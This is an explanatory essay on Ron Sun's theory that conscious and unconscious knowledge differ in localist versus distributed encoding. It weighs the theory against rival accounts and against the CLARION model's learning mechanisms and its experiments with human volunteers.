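# Ron Sun's computational account of consciousness as the difference between explicit and implicit knowledge

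## The question Sun set out to answer

People can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how, yet they can recite every step of a long division. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun wanted to explain what mechanism makes the difference, precisely enough to build it into a computer program. In 1999 he proposed that conscious and unconscious mental processes differ in how the mind encodes knowledge. In his account, conscious knowledge is explicit, meaning that a person can access, state and manipulate it. It is encoded in units that each stand for one identifiable thing. Unconscious knowledge is implicit. It shows in performance, but the person cannot readily state it, and it is encoded as patterns across many units that have no meaning individually.

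Psychologists came to this question late. Gök (2009), in *Modeling Consciousness*, recounts how behaviourists excluded mental states from psychology in the early twentieth century and how cognitive psychologists began studying most of them again from about the 1950s. They did not take up consciousness until the 1980s. By then, researchers had many findings about unconscious processes and could treat consciousness as a variable, present in one process and absent from a similar one. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) observe that many current theories take this approach, trying to explain what separates processes that come with conscious experience from those that do not.

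Computational theories can locate consciousness in what a system does with its representations or, as Sun's does, in the representations themselves. Atkinson and two co-authors (2000) sorted the existing models this way, and O'Brien and Opie (1999) drew much the same distinction in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*.

### The papers

Sun builds computer models of how people reason, learn and act. He has spent three decades on one of them, CLARION, which joins a level of explicit knowledge to a level of implicit knowledge. An earlier model, CONSYDERR, imitated commonsense reasoning by mixing rules with judgements of similarity. It already combined the two kinds of encoding that his later theory of consciousness depends on.

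The theory first appeared in *Learning, action, and consciousness* (1997), in the journal *Neural Networks*. Sun reviewed a range of psychological experiments there and matched the distinction between conscious and unconscious to the one between explicit and implicit learning and what each produces. "Accounting for the computational basis of consciousness", the central statement of the theory, appeared in *Consciousness and Cognition* in December 1999. It bases the explanation on the two kinds of representation instead, and uses the two kinds of learning as part of the evidence. Also in 1999, Sun published a separate evaluation of other people's computational models in a special issue of the *Journal of Intelligent Systems*, *Intelligent Systems, Consciousness and Cognition*.

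Sun's own *List of Publications on Consciousness* continues with a short 2001 article in *Cognitive Systems Research* on computation, reduction and the purpose of consciousness. The book *Duality of the Mind* came out in 2002. Sun and Andrew Coward then set out what a rigorous theory of consciousness would have to look like in *Criteria for an effective theory of consciousness and some preliminary attempts* (2004). They took their standard from the physical sciences, where a theory is a hierarchy of descriptions, and causal relations at the level of everyday phenomena follow from relations among fewer and simpler things at lower levels. Sun later wrote a handbook chapter, *Computational models of consciousness* (2007), with Stan Franklin, the developer of a model called IDA. It compares models that divide the mind into two systems with models that use only one.

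The comparative papers warrant some caution. Gök points out that Sun and Franklin developed CLARION and IDA, and finds the 2004 and 2007 evaluations "arguably and understandably" closer to the viewpoint of their own models.

### Learning without being able to say what

The psychological starting point is implicit learning, in which people get better at a task and cannot state what they have learned. In the early 1980s the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked volunteers to manage an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each trial the volunteer chose a workforce, from 100 to 1,200 in steps of a hundred, and the computer reported how much sugar the factory had made. The factory opened with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and the volunteer had to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. A simple equation, which the volunteers never saw, governed the results:

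*output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise*

Here workforce is in hundreds of workers and output is in thousands of tons. Output always stays between 1 and 12, and the noise is randomly −1, 0 or +1. Because of the noise, Berry and Broadbent accepted any output within 1,000 tons of the target.

The middle term, which subtracts the previous output, makes the task hard for the volunteer. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the volunteer, reasoning that more sugar needs more workers, raises the workforce from 600 to 900. Leaving out the noise, output rises to 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the volunteer keeps 900 workers, output then falls to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and continues to alternate between the two levels. Yet if output is already 9,000 tons, 900 workers keep it there. No rule that predicts output from the number of workers alone can therefore be right.

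Volunteers who practised over blocks of thirty trials got better at hitting the target, but not correspondingly better at answering written questions about what the factory would do under a given change of workforce. Berry and Broadbent also tried the reverse. They explained to some volunteers how the system worked, and those volunteers answered the questions better but controlled the factory no better. This makes it difficult to explain the first result by saying that the questionnaire was just harder than the task.

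In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) concluded from such experiments that people can learn a skill without first being given the rules and without being able to state the rules they use. They pointed to the same split between performing a skill and explaining it in two other laboratory tasks. In artificial grammar learning, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and later tell which new strings follow them. In serial reaction tasks, people press keys in response to a sequence of signals and speed up when the sequence has a pattern. The split is not always permanent. Using a control task like the sugar factory, Stanley and colleagues (1989) found that people's ability to explain what they were doing grew with practice but lagged behind their performance.

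Not everyone accepts that unconscious knowledge explains these results. In *The self-organizing consciousness*, Perruchet and Vinter (2002) argued that much of what passes for unconscious cognition can be explained without it, and that some of the phenomena that do seem to require it are empirically unreliable. In the factory task, for example, a volunteer might consciously remember a handful of situations ("output was low, I put in 800, it worked") and do well by repeating what worked, yet fail a questionnaire that asks about other situations. The volunteer's knowledge would then be explicit but fragmentary. Sun replied in a two-page commentary in the same volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The dispute concerns a basic assumption of his account, because explaining the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge presupposes that people have both.

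### One unit or many

If people have implicit knowledge, it is hard to see how all their knowledge could consist of stored statements that some inner process looks up and applies. The mind ought to be able to report any rule it can look up. Cleeremans (2014), reviewing two decades of work on implicit learning, describes the difficulty of explaining unconscious cognition on these classical assumptions and credits connectionism with supplying new foundations.

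A connectionist network is a model made of simple linked units. Each unit has a level of activity, and each link has a positive or negative strength that determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. Learning consists of small changes to these strengths. McClelland and Cleeremans write in *Consciousness and Connectionist Models* that researchers use such networks to model processes including perception, memory and the learning behind behaviour. Neurons inspired these networks, but a unit need not correspond to a particular neuron.

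There are two ways for such a network to represent a thing. In a localist representation each unit stands for one identifiable item or concept. In a distributed representation an item is a pattern over many units, none of which has a meaning of its own. Here are four animals in both codes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one:

| Animal | Localist code, four units | Distributed code, three units |
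|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Hen | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Trout | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

In the localist code, any part of the system can check a single unit to determine whether a cat is present. In the distributed code, the first unit is active for cat, dog and trout alike, so its activity alone gives little information about which animal is present. The same is true of the other two units, so identifying the animal requires the whole pattern.

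The two networks also differ in how they store what they learn. Suppose each learns that cats scratch and that the other three animals do not, by linking its animal units to a further unit, "scratches", which switches on when its total input exceeds ½. In the localist network, the link from the cat unit has strength 1 and the other links have strength 0, so anyone inspecting the network can read the cat link as the sentence *if cat, then scratches*. In the distributed network, the links from the three units can have strengths ½, ½ and −1. The cat pattern then sends ½ + ½ = 1, which switches the unit on. The dog and the hen each send ½ − 1 = −½, and the trout sends ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so the unit stays off for them. The distributed network behaves exactly as the localist one does, but no single link holds the knowledge about cats, and changing any of the strengths would alter the response to other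 animals as well.

The resemblance to the sugar volunteers is clear, and Sun's theory depends on taking it literally. This example has only three units and four animals. A realistic network may have hundreds of units with graded activity, and even a patient observer has trouble working out what its strengths mean.

### Two senses of "conscious"

So far "conscious" has meant something like "available to be stated and used". The philosopher Ned Block argued that theorists habitually confuse this sense of the word with another, and his distinction bears on what any theory like Sun's can explain.

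In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block did not consider the control of speech necessary, since a chimpanzee that cannot talk may still have access-conscious states. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Block conceded that nobody can define it without circularity and that one can only point to examples.

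The two usually occur together, so Block used unusual cases to separate them. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have a blind area in their field of view. They say they see nothing when an experimenter flashes a line there, but some can reliably guess whether it is vertical or horizontal when pressed. This condition, called blindsight, does not separate the two senses, because such patients seem to lack both the experience of the line and any free use of the information. Block therefore imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt these guesses at will. This patient would simply know that there is a line and could use that knowledge in reasoning and speech, without any visual experience of it. The perceptual state behind the knowledge would then be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. For the opposite case, Block suggested an animal that still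 has experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. Block presented both cases as coherently conceivable and did not claim to know of any actual case of the first kind.

Access is a functional notion because a state is access-conscious by virtue of what its content can do in the rest of the system. A theory that describes the mechanism by which some contents become available and others do not has therefore fully explained access. Phenomenal consciousness, in Block's view, is not functional, so the same theory may leave it unexplained. Block's example was the proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that neurons firing in step, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, underlie experience. Such synchrony might well explain how the brain binds the redness, squareness and motion of one object together, but it would not explain what it is like to see the red,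 or why a brain with the same rhythms could not have different experiences or none. The philosopher David Chalmers put the general point as a question, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* quotes. Once we have explained discrimination, access and report, he asked, "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?"

Sun's criterion for explicit knowledge is accessibility, meaning how directly the rest of the system can read and use a representation. This appears to be a criterion for something close to Block's access consciousness. Whether it also applies to phenomenal consciousness, or experience, depends on a premise that divides the field. *Computational models of consciousness* acknowledges that modellers generally assume mechanistic explanations to be both necessary and sufficient, while Block's argument assumes that functionalism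 about experience is false. Block did allow that a reductionist might identify phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, so that explaining one would explain the other. Coward and Sun set out to make explicit the causal relationships contained in the definitions of both kinds of consciousness and to trace them down to perception, memory and skill learning.

Block's warning applies most directly to claims about what consciousness is for. Theorists had reasoned that because blindsight patients lack consciousness of the line and cannot use the information about it, consciousness must have the function of making information usable. Block called this a fallacy because it attributes an obvious function of access to experience. Sun's 1999 paper also assigns consciousness a function, which is to improve performance through what Sun calls synergy between explicit and implicit knowledge.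 If "consciousness" there means access, researchers can test the claim by comparing learners who have explicit knowledge with learners who do not. If it means experience, they would also need an argument connecting experience to access.

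## How conscious and unconscious knowledge differ in their encoding

Sun argues that the sugar-factory volunteers cannot state what they have learned because their skill is itself a distributed encoding. He made the argument piecemeal over several papers. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. People can read, state and manipulate their explicit knowledge directly. They cannot do this with their implicit knowledge, although it guides what they do.
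2. In a localist encoding each unit has a meaning of its own, so a process can read it singly. In a distributed encoding the units have no such meanings, so a process cannot.
3. A mind that holds explicit knowledge in localist form and implicit knowledge in distributed form will therefore show the difference in accessibility described in step 1.
4. Conscious processes work with explicit knowledge, and unconscious processes with implicit knowledge.
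5. The difference in encoding therefore explains the difference between conscious and unconscious.

*The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, a conference paper by Slusarz and Sun (2001), uses the first three steps together to justify the design of a model. Step 4 comes from *Learning, action, and consciousness*. The conclusion is the thesis of the central 1999 article and of Sun's *Computation, reduction, and teleology of consciousness* (2001).

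In their conference paper, Slusarz and Sun claim only that the character of distributed units "accords well with the inaccessibility of implicit knowledge". Other arrangements would also fit. For example, a store of readable localist units would be just as inaccessible if it had no link to the parts of the mind that control speech. To explain the inaccessibility, Sun has to show that encoding accounts for it better than the alternatives do. The main attraction of the encoding account is that inaccessibility follows from the form of the knowledge, so the theorist does not have to add a barrier.

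### Reducing one difference to another

Sun claimed in *Computation, reduction, and teleology of consciousness* that this explanation "reduces the phenomenological difference to a mechanistic difference". The phenomenological difference is the one a person notices. A volunteer who knows a rule can consult and repeat it, while 800 workers merely seems about right to a volunteer who has only the skill. A mechanistic difference is one that an engineer could describe in terms of units, links and patterns, without mentioning awareness. Reducing the first to the second means showing that the noticed difference is what one should expect given the mechanism.

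Sun explains the difference between conscious and unconscious knowledge as a difference in encoding. He can do this without explaining what consciousness is, just as one can explain why one lamp is brighter than another without explaining what light is. Block's question about experience remains for later.

Step 2 also needs a qualification, which Slusarz and Sun put in a footnote. Distributed representations are not wholly inaccessible. Access to them is less direct and immediate, and may require "indirect, transformational processes". The animal code shows what such a process could be. Suppose the three-unit patterns feed a second layer of four units, each of which switches on when its total input exceeds ½:

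| Second-layer unit | Strengths of its three links | Cat (1 1 0) | Dog (1 0 1) | Hen (0 1 1) | Trout (1 1 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½, ½, −1 | **1** | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Second | ½, −1, ½ | −½ | **1** | −½ | 0 |
| Third | −1, ½, ½ | −½ | −½ | **1** | 0 |
| Fourth | ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ | ⅖ | ⅖ | ⅖ | **⅗** |

Only the inputs in bold exceed ½, so each unit responds to a single animal and the second layer holds the localist code. The pattern already contained this information, but extracting it took an extra layer and twelve link strengths, which a real network would have to learn.

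Accessibility then seems to depend on how much effort access takes. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, still puts it comparatively, saying that explicit processes are "relatively easily accessible to consciousness" and implicit ones less so. The phrase "to consciousness" is slightly awkward for the theory. If consciousness does the accessing, encoding explains which knowledge reaches it but not consciousness itself. In the argument above, by contrast, access is supposed to explain consciousness.

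### Compiled skill, strength and stability

Much of Sun's case is criticism of other mechanisms, especially those in existing computer models of cognition. One of these is compiled skill. Some cognitive architectures (programs meant to model the whole mind) keep facts in a declarative memory and skills in a procedural one, usually as if-then rules. Practice turns the facts into rules. A learner driver begins by reciting "clutch down, then change gear" and ends by just doing it. Slusarz and Sun accept that declarative and procedural knowledge correspond roughly to explicit and implicit knowledge. But if-then rules are among the most readable forms of knowledge, so if the driver cannot state one, it must be because the designer has barred other processes from inspecting it. That builds in the inaccessibility the model was meant to explain. Slusarz and Sun also object that work on these architectures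 has almost exclusively had explicit knowledge come first and skill follow, whereas the sugar-factory volunteers acquired the skill without being given the rule.

Another candidate is strength, the proposal that a content becomes conscious when its activity passes some threshold. An objection suggested by step 2 is that doubling the activity in the cat pattern, from 1 1 0 to 2 2 0, does not make the first unit distinguish a cat from a dog or a trout. The same objection applies to stability, the proposal that a content becomes conscious when the network settles into a steady state. A steady pattern gives other processes more time to read it, but its units remain individually meaningless.

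These objections are less damaging than they look, because strength and stability help explain why knowledge is conscious at one moment and not another, which encoding does not. When experimenters flash a word for about ten milliseconds and immediately cover it with a meaningless pattern, people report seeing no word, though it may affect how they respond to the next one. If the word stays on the screen for half a second, they see it, but the brain presumably uses the same code for it in both cases. Similarly, someone who knows the steps of long division doesn't think about them all day, yet the knowledge stays explicit. Encoding can at most determine which knowledge is *able* to become conscious. To explain what is conscious at a given moment, Sun needs another factor, such as which of the localist units are active.

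### Experience as a settled pattern

O'Brien and Opie agree with Sun that conscious and unconscious knowledge differ in the representations themselves, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which representations are conscious. They call their account a vehicle theory, where a vehicle is the physical thing that carries a content, as ink carries a sentence. They use the term "process theories" for accounts based on what a system does with its representations. In *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (1997), they objected that process theories make experience consist of information-processing effects. This is counter-intuitive because a pain seems to have effects, such as making a person pull a hand away, rather than to be made up of them.

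A distributed network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its links, even when every unit is inactive, and represents things at a given moment through the activity of its units. When an input arrives, activity passes among the units until the pattern stops changing. O'Brien and Opie call this settled pattern an explicit representation and hold that experience consists of such patterns. On their account, whatever is stored only in the link strengths is unconscious, and so is activity that has not yet settled. Their sense of "explicit" differs from Sun's, because a settled pattern need not contain any unit that has a meaning on its own.

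When a practised volunteer's network settles on a pattern that stands for 800 workers, O'Brien and Opie would count the pattern as an experience, perhaps the feeling that 800 is right. Sun would count it as implicit because it is distributed. They disagree about such settled patterns, but they need not disagree about the knowledge behind the choice. The volunteer cannot state how workforce, past output and present output are related. In a distributed network, that knowledge is stored in the link strengths, which are outside consciousness in both theories.

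The flashed word favours O'Brien and Opie, because its encoding is the same whether or not anyone sees it, and they can say that the second display interrupts the network before it settles. Implicit learning is harder for them to explain. If a volunteer's network settles on every trial but the volunteer can report only the choice, their theory implies a good deal of experience that the volunteer can never report. Block thought that experience without access was conceivable, but it is hard to see how to check this, because most experiments rely on report as their evidence of experience. O'Brien and Opie also have to say how still a pattern must be to count as settled. Activity in a living brain rarely stops changing, and a sharp boundary between settled and unsettled would need independent justification.

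### Consciousness by degrees

Cleeremans draws no sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious processing. In his view, both rest on the same computational principles, and a content becomes more available to consciousness as the quality of its representation rises. Quality has three components: strength (how many units take part and how active they are), stability (how long the pattern lasts) and distinctiveness (how little it overlaps with the patterns for similar things). Weak, fleeting or easily confused representations can still influence behaviour, which is why people can respond to regularities they cannot describe.

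Cleeremans's account comes close to Sun's on distinctiveness. In the distributed animal code, cat and dog share one active unit, and cat and trout share two, while in the localist code no two animals share any. A localist code is therefore as distinctive as a code can be, and Cleeremans could treat Sun's explicit knowledge, which is encoded this way, as one end of a scale. Sun has already conceded that accessibility comes in degrees. The remaining dispute is whether the mind needs two kinds of encoding or one kind that varies in quality.

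*The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task* (2017) classes accounts like Cleeremans's as single-system views and accounts like Sun's as multiple-system views, and rates single-system views as more parsimonious. In single-system views, the same learning system produces faster reactions while its associations are weak and knowledge that people can state once those associations are strong. Multiple-system theorists must also explain how unconscious information gets into the conscious system, or how a separate system builds explicit knowledge on its own. Sun answers with bottom-up learning, in which the explicit level draws rules from the implicit one.

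The existing data do not easily decide between Sun's account and Cleeremans's. Stanley and colleagues found that explanation improves with practice but lags behind performance. This fits Cleeremans's account, since an association may be strong enough to guide a choice before it is strong enough to report. It also fits Sun's, since the skill has to exist before the mind can draw rules from it. The two accounts ought to differ on how a rule appears. In the model that Slusarz and Sun describe, a rule either recommends an action or does not, so each rule should appear all at once. But a volunteer who acquired several partial rules one after another would still seem to improve smoothly, and so would an average over many volunteers.

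Expert skill is hard to explain for any account that relies on strength alone. A touch typist's knowledge of the keyboard must be strong and stable after years of practice, yet many typists struggle to say which letter lies to the left of another. Sun's account expects this difficulty because it holds that practice strengthens a distributed skill without changing its form. Cleeremans explains it by adding a further condition for consciousness, that the system must also learn to redescribe its own activity, so that it represents both a thing and the fact that it has a representation of that thing. Without such a redescription, a strong representation could guide the typist's fingers and remain unconscious.

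Cleeremans reports a more general objection to looking for consciousness in the properties of representations. The philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson (2004) argued against assuming that content is represented in consciousness whenever a neural system represents it. They held that conscious states cannot be analysed apart from the environment with which a creature interacts. The objection applies most directly to O'Brien and Opie. In *Duality of the Mind*, Sun built the architecture around involvement with the world, which gives its representations a history of interaction. But the encoding argument rests only on their internal form.

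### Who reads the unit

In the localist animal code the first unit means "cat", but perhaps only to the modeller. McClelland and Cleeremans describe localist networks as ones in which the modeller decides in advance which item each of certain units stands for. Renaming the cat unit "unit 1" would not change the network's behaviour, because the next unit receives a number without a label. Roy, who argues in *A theory of the brain* (2012) that the brain uses localist representation widely, writes that the two encodings differ "only in the interpretation and meaning of the units". If he is right, step 2 may be a fact about how easily scientists can read a network, and it would not follow that the network can read itself.

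Some of the difference between the localist and distributed codes remains without the labels. For any observer, detecting a cat takes one link in the localist code and three in the distributed code.

An observer can read the rule *if cat, then scratches* off a link in the localist network, but no unit in the network can, because units receive activity through links and never receive a link's strength as an input. The localist network therefore has no more access to its own rule than the distributed network has. For a system to examine a rule, the rule must be in a form that other processes can operate on.

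CLARION meets this requirement. The rules at its top level are separate items, and the program reads them, keeps a score of how each one has done, and deletes those that do badly. But Sun and his colleagues wrote the procedures that read these rules, and wrote none that inspects the link strengths at the bottom level in the same way. Accessibility in the model therefore depends on both the encoding and a process designed to read it. Influence on behaviour does not distinguish the explicit level, since both levels contribute to the choice of action. *Dual Cognitive Architecture* (2023), which is about machines that learn throughout their lifetime, takes the distinction between direct and indirect access from CLARION but changes its basis, making the explicit module the one that encodes sensory data directly.

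Large language models complicate this distinction because they are networks, trained on enormous amounts of text, that can state rules as well as follow them. Sun classes what they do as implicit, comparable to human intuition, and argues that their ability to handle symbols is limited, as it is in human implicit processes. This argument is weaker now because the models have become much better at formal reasoning since 2024. Sun could answer that a model gains an explicit level, made of words, when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back. That would preserve the link between explicit knowledge and discrete symbols, but the symbols would be in the text the model wrote, and the network using them would still be distributed.

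Slusarz and Sun come nearest to answering the question of who reads the unit in their footnote about indirect access, and its argument has some force. Reading a localist unit takes the same simple operation whichever item it stands for, while a distributed code needs a separately learned set of link strengths for each item that a process has to pick out. The difference is trivial with four animals, but with the tens of thousands of concepts that an adult has, it could well determine what a person can put into words at short notice. This defends a weaker claim than step 5, because it makes localist encoding one way of keeping access easy for a system that already has something able to use it.

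## How the two-level model learns, and how it compares with human learners

CLARION stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ONline. A connectionist network at the bottom level learns a skill by trial and error, and the program draws explicit rules from its successes while it is still acting. Sun and colleagues published the version described here in 1998 and tried it on a simulated submarine that has to cross a minefield.

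### One cycle of the program

At every step the program receives a description of its current state, *x*, such as how close the mines are in each direction and where the target lies. The bottom level gives each possible action *a* a score, *Q(x, a)*, which estimates the total reward the program will collect from then on if it takes that action, with later rewards counting for less. The top level finds the rules that apply to *x* and the actions they recommend. The program combines the scores and recommendations to choose an action, performs it, and observes the new state *y* and any reward *r*. Both levels then learn from the result.

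The bottom level learns by Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989. Before acting, the network predicted *Q(x, a)*. Afterwards the program has a better estimate, because it knows what reward it received and what it can now do. The error is the difference between the two:

*error = r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)*

Here *b* stands for any action available in the new state, and "max" means the highest score among those actions. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the network scores a left turn at 0.4, the turn brings no immediate reward, the best action in the new state scores 0.6, and *γ* is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14. The turn went slightly better than predicted, so the program raises its score by backpropagation, which traces the error at the output back through the network and adjusts each link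 according to its contribution. Over many crossings, the reward for reaching the target raises the scores of the last moves, then of the moves before those, until the program can choose turns that lead to reward much later.

The bottom level is only partly distributed. Each action has its own output unit, and Wilson, Lynch and colleagues, in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, also give each input feature its own unit. Only the hidden units between input and output lack individual meanings. This fits the reports of the sugar-factory volunteers, who could describe the situation and their choice but not what connected them.

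To choose an action, the program adds up the recommendations of the two levels:

*value of a = w1 × v + w2 × q*

Here *v* is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 if none does, and *q* is the network's score for it. The weights *w1* and *w2* determine how much each level counts. The 1998 program sets them by probability matching, which in the version that Wilson and colleagues describe gives each level an influence proportional to its past success. The program does not always take the action with the highest value. It picks action *a* with the probability

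*p(a) = e^(value of a / α) ÷ Σ e^(value of i / α)*

where *e* is about 2.718 and Σ adds up the terms for all the possible actions *i*. The number *α* (alpha) controls randomness. When it is small, the program nearly always takes the best-looking action, and when it is large, the program chooses almost evenly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *w1* is 0.2, *w2* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.1, and that the network scores a left turn at 0.5 and going straight on at 0.6. If no rule applies, the values are 0.40 and 0.48, and the program turns left about 31% of the time. If a rule recommends the left turn, the value of turning left rises to 0.60 and the program does so about 77% of the time. A rule can therefore override the network's preference, though the network's scores still affect the choice.

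### From a success to a rule

The program makes a new rule when *r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)* exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the step. This quantity is the bottom level's error, so a rule appears when an action turns out sufficiently better than the network predicted. The left turn, with an error of 0.14, would produce a rule if the threshold were 0.1 but not if it were 0.2. The rule's condition includes every detail of the state *x*, so at first the rule applies only if exactly the same situation recurs.

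Experience then widens or narrows the condition. For each rule, and for each version of it that differs by one value, the program counts positive matches (*PM*), the times the condition held, the program took the action and the result was good. It also counts negative matches (*NM*), when the result was not good. From these it estimates a success rate:

*s = (PM + 1) ÷ (PM + NM + 2)*

The added 1 and 2 prevent the program from trusting a short record too much, since a single success gives ⅔ rather than 100%. The information gain of a condition *A* over a condition *B*, for the same action, is

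*IG(A, B) = log₂ s(A) − log₂ s(B)*

A gain of 1 means that the success rate under *A* is twice that under *B*. The program compares each rule with a "match-all" rule, which recommends the same action as that rule, but in every situation. For example, if a rule has 7 successes and 1 failure, and the match-all rule has 19 of each, their estimated success rates are 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 and 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The gain is then log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68, which means the action works much better under the rule's condition than in general.

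When this gain is high enough, the program tries adding one permitted value to the condition, so that the rule covers more situations. When the gain is too low, it looks for a better version with one fewer permitted value, and deletes the rule if narrowing leaves it unable to match anything. Wilson and colleagues give the example of people learning the repeating sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. The first rule might be "after 1 2 3 2 3, expect 4". Widening can drop the opening 1 without harm, but widening too far can produce "after 2 3, expect 4". That rule fails the first time 2 3 appears, because another 2 follows, and the program must narrow it again.

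CLARION forms a new rule by recording a situation and an action that worked in it. The network proposes the action and supplies the prediction against which the program measures success. Sun calls this bottom-up learning, although the program never translates the network's link strengths into rules. A new rule therefore resembles the remembered situations that sceptics use to explain the sugar-factory results.

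### Crossing the minefield

The US Naval Research Laboratory had developed the minefield task. Volunteers watched an instrument panel with seven sonar gauges, covering an arc from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right, and gauges for fuel and for the direction and distance of the target. They had 200 steps to reach the target through 60 mines, which the computer laid out afresh in each episode. The tight time limit left little room for working things out. Sun and colleagues trained people in several ways, chosen to engage explicit thinking more or less, and adjusted the model to match:

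| Condition | What the volunteers did | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 episodes a day for five days | Nothing |
| Verbalising | The same, but they also watched replays of some episodes and said what they had been thinking | Lower thresholds for rule learning, and replay of stored episodes |
| Over-verbalising | One session of 25 episodes, verbalising on 15 of them | Thresholds lower still |
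| Second task | Navigated while listening to a list, about one item every three seconds, and responding to items of a given category | Much higher thresholds |
| Transfer | Trained with 30 mines, with or without the second task, until they succeeded 80% of the time, then faced 60 mines without it | Higher thresholds for the group with the second task |

In each experiment, Sun and colleagues compared ten people with ten runs of the model. The second task lowered success rates in both, and people who had trained with it still did worse after it stopped. Over the first four days, a group that verbalised from the first day outperformed one that had not yet begun, and the model showed a similar gain from verbalising. People who verbalised too much succeeded in 10% of episodes, compared with 33% for people in the regular verbalising condition. One over-verbaliser reached 60%, and without that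 person the group's average was about 3%. In the standard, verbalising and second-task conditions, the learning curves of people and model correlated at .82 to .91.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because learning curves usually rise quickly and then level off, so two of them tend to correlate even if different mechanisms produced them. Also, with groups of only ten, a comparison that finds no significant difference between people and the model could easily miss a moderate one.

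The thresholds are a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues set them differently for each condition, based on how they thought that condition affected explicit thinking. Lowering the thresholds somewhat improved the model's performance, but lowering them further harmed it, presumably because the program then turned poor moves into rules. Unless something independent of the results determines where the harm begins, the model could have fit either better or worse performance. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot directly verify what each level contributes in people.

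Some of the gap may be due to factors other than verbalising. Volunteers who watched replays got extra exposure to their own crossings, which is why the model received replays too. The over-verbalisers had only 25 episodes of practice, while the others had 500 over the five days, and Sun and colleagues do not say how much practice the 33% reflects.

The study tests the theory of consciousness quite indirectly. Sun and colleagues present it as work on skill learning and describe the two levels as declarative and procedural. *Learning, action, and consciousness*, published the year before, makes the connection to consciousness. The minefield results concern success rates. Sun and colleagues asked some volunteers to talk, but did not compare what they said with the rules at the model's top level. That comparison would test the theory better, because the program contains a complete list of its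 explicit rules at every moment. If the top level corresponds to what people know consciously, volunteers should be able to state roughly the same kind of rules at roughly the same stage of practice.

### What consciousness is for

Sun holds that the function of consciousness is synergy, which Slusarz and Sun define as explicit and implicit processes performing better together than either does alone. *Computation, reduction, and teleology of consciousness* presents this interaction between conscious and unconscious processes as an account that encompasses earlier views of what consciousness does. In CLARION, the two levels have complementary strengths. The bottom-level network improves gradually and can apply what it has learned to similar situations, while the top level can adopt a rule after one success or accept one from a teacher.

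The minefield results support part of this. Performance fell when a second task occupied explicit thinking and rose when volunteers verbalised. But showing synergy also requires comparing both levels together with each level alone, and no volunteer used only one level. Slusarz and Sun consider it difficult, if not impossible, to find a task that engages only one kind of learning.

They applied the model to an experiment by Stanley and colleagues, who used the sugar factory and a second task with the same equation, in which volunteers steer the mood of an imaginary person. One group worked without help and one verbalised after every ten trials. Another saw twelve examples of correct responses, and a further group learned a rule: choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. The scores are the average number of trials on target out of ten:

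| Group | Factory, people | Factory, model | Person, people | Person, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Verbalising | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The model reproduces the overall pattern, though in the person task people did best with the rule and the model did best with the examples. The rule group's score in the factory task is surprisingly low. Their rule, to choose the value halfway between the current output and the target, is exactly what the equation requires. Allowing for noise and rounding, anyone who followed it on every trial would be on target at least two-thirds of the time, but these volunteers were on target only 40% of the time. Knowing the rule doubled their score, but they did not follow it consistently. CLARION offers a natural explanation, because a rule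 at the top level competes with the network's learned responses, which had four times the weight of the rules in this simulation.

The over-verbalising result rules out the simple claim that more explicit thinking is always better, but it does not refute synergy, because explicit thinking could have a function that it performs only under suitable conditions. Sun then has to explain those conditions, and an experiment by Berry and Broadbent suggests one. Volunteers again steered an imaginary person. For some, the person's mood depended on their latest input, and for others on the input before that, which is harder to notice. When the experimenters told people to search for the rule, those with the obvious rule improved and those with the obscure one got worse. Once the experimenters revealed which input mattered, both groups did better than people left to themselves. Explicit thinking seems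 to help when the rule is easy to find or someone supplies it. The minefield task, with its many gauges, may offer few rules that a person could find by talking.

### Whether unconscious knowledge is necessary

Perruchet and Vinter reject the bottom level as a store of knowledge. In their view, the only mental representations are the ones a person is currently experiencing. Unconscious processes in the nervous system produce these experiences but do not represent facts or draw inferences. They claim only that psychologists can do without unconscious knowledge, not that they can prove it impossible. They reason that everyone can observe consciousness, whereas unconscious knowledge is a postulate with no built-in limits on what it can do.

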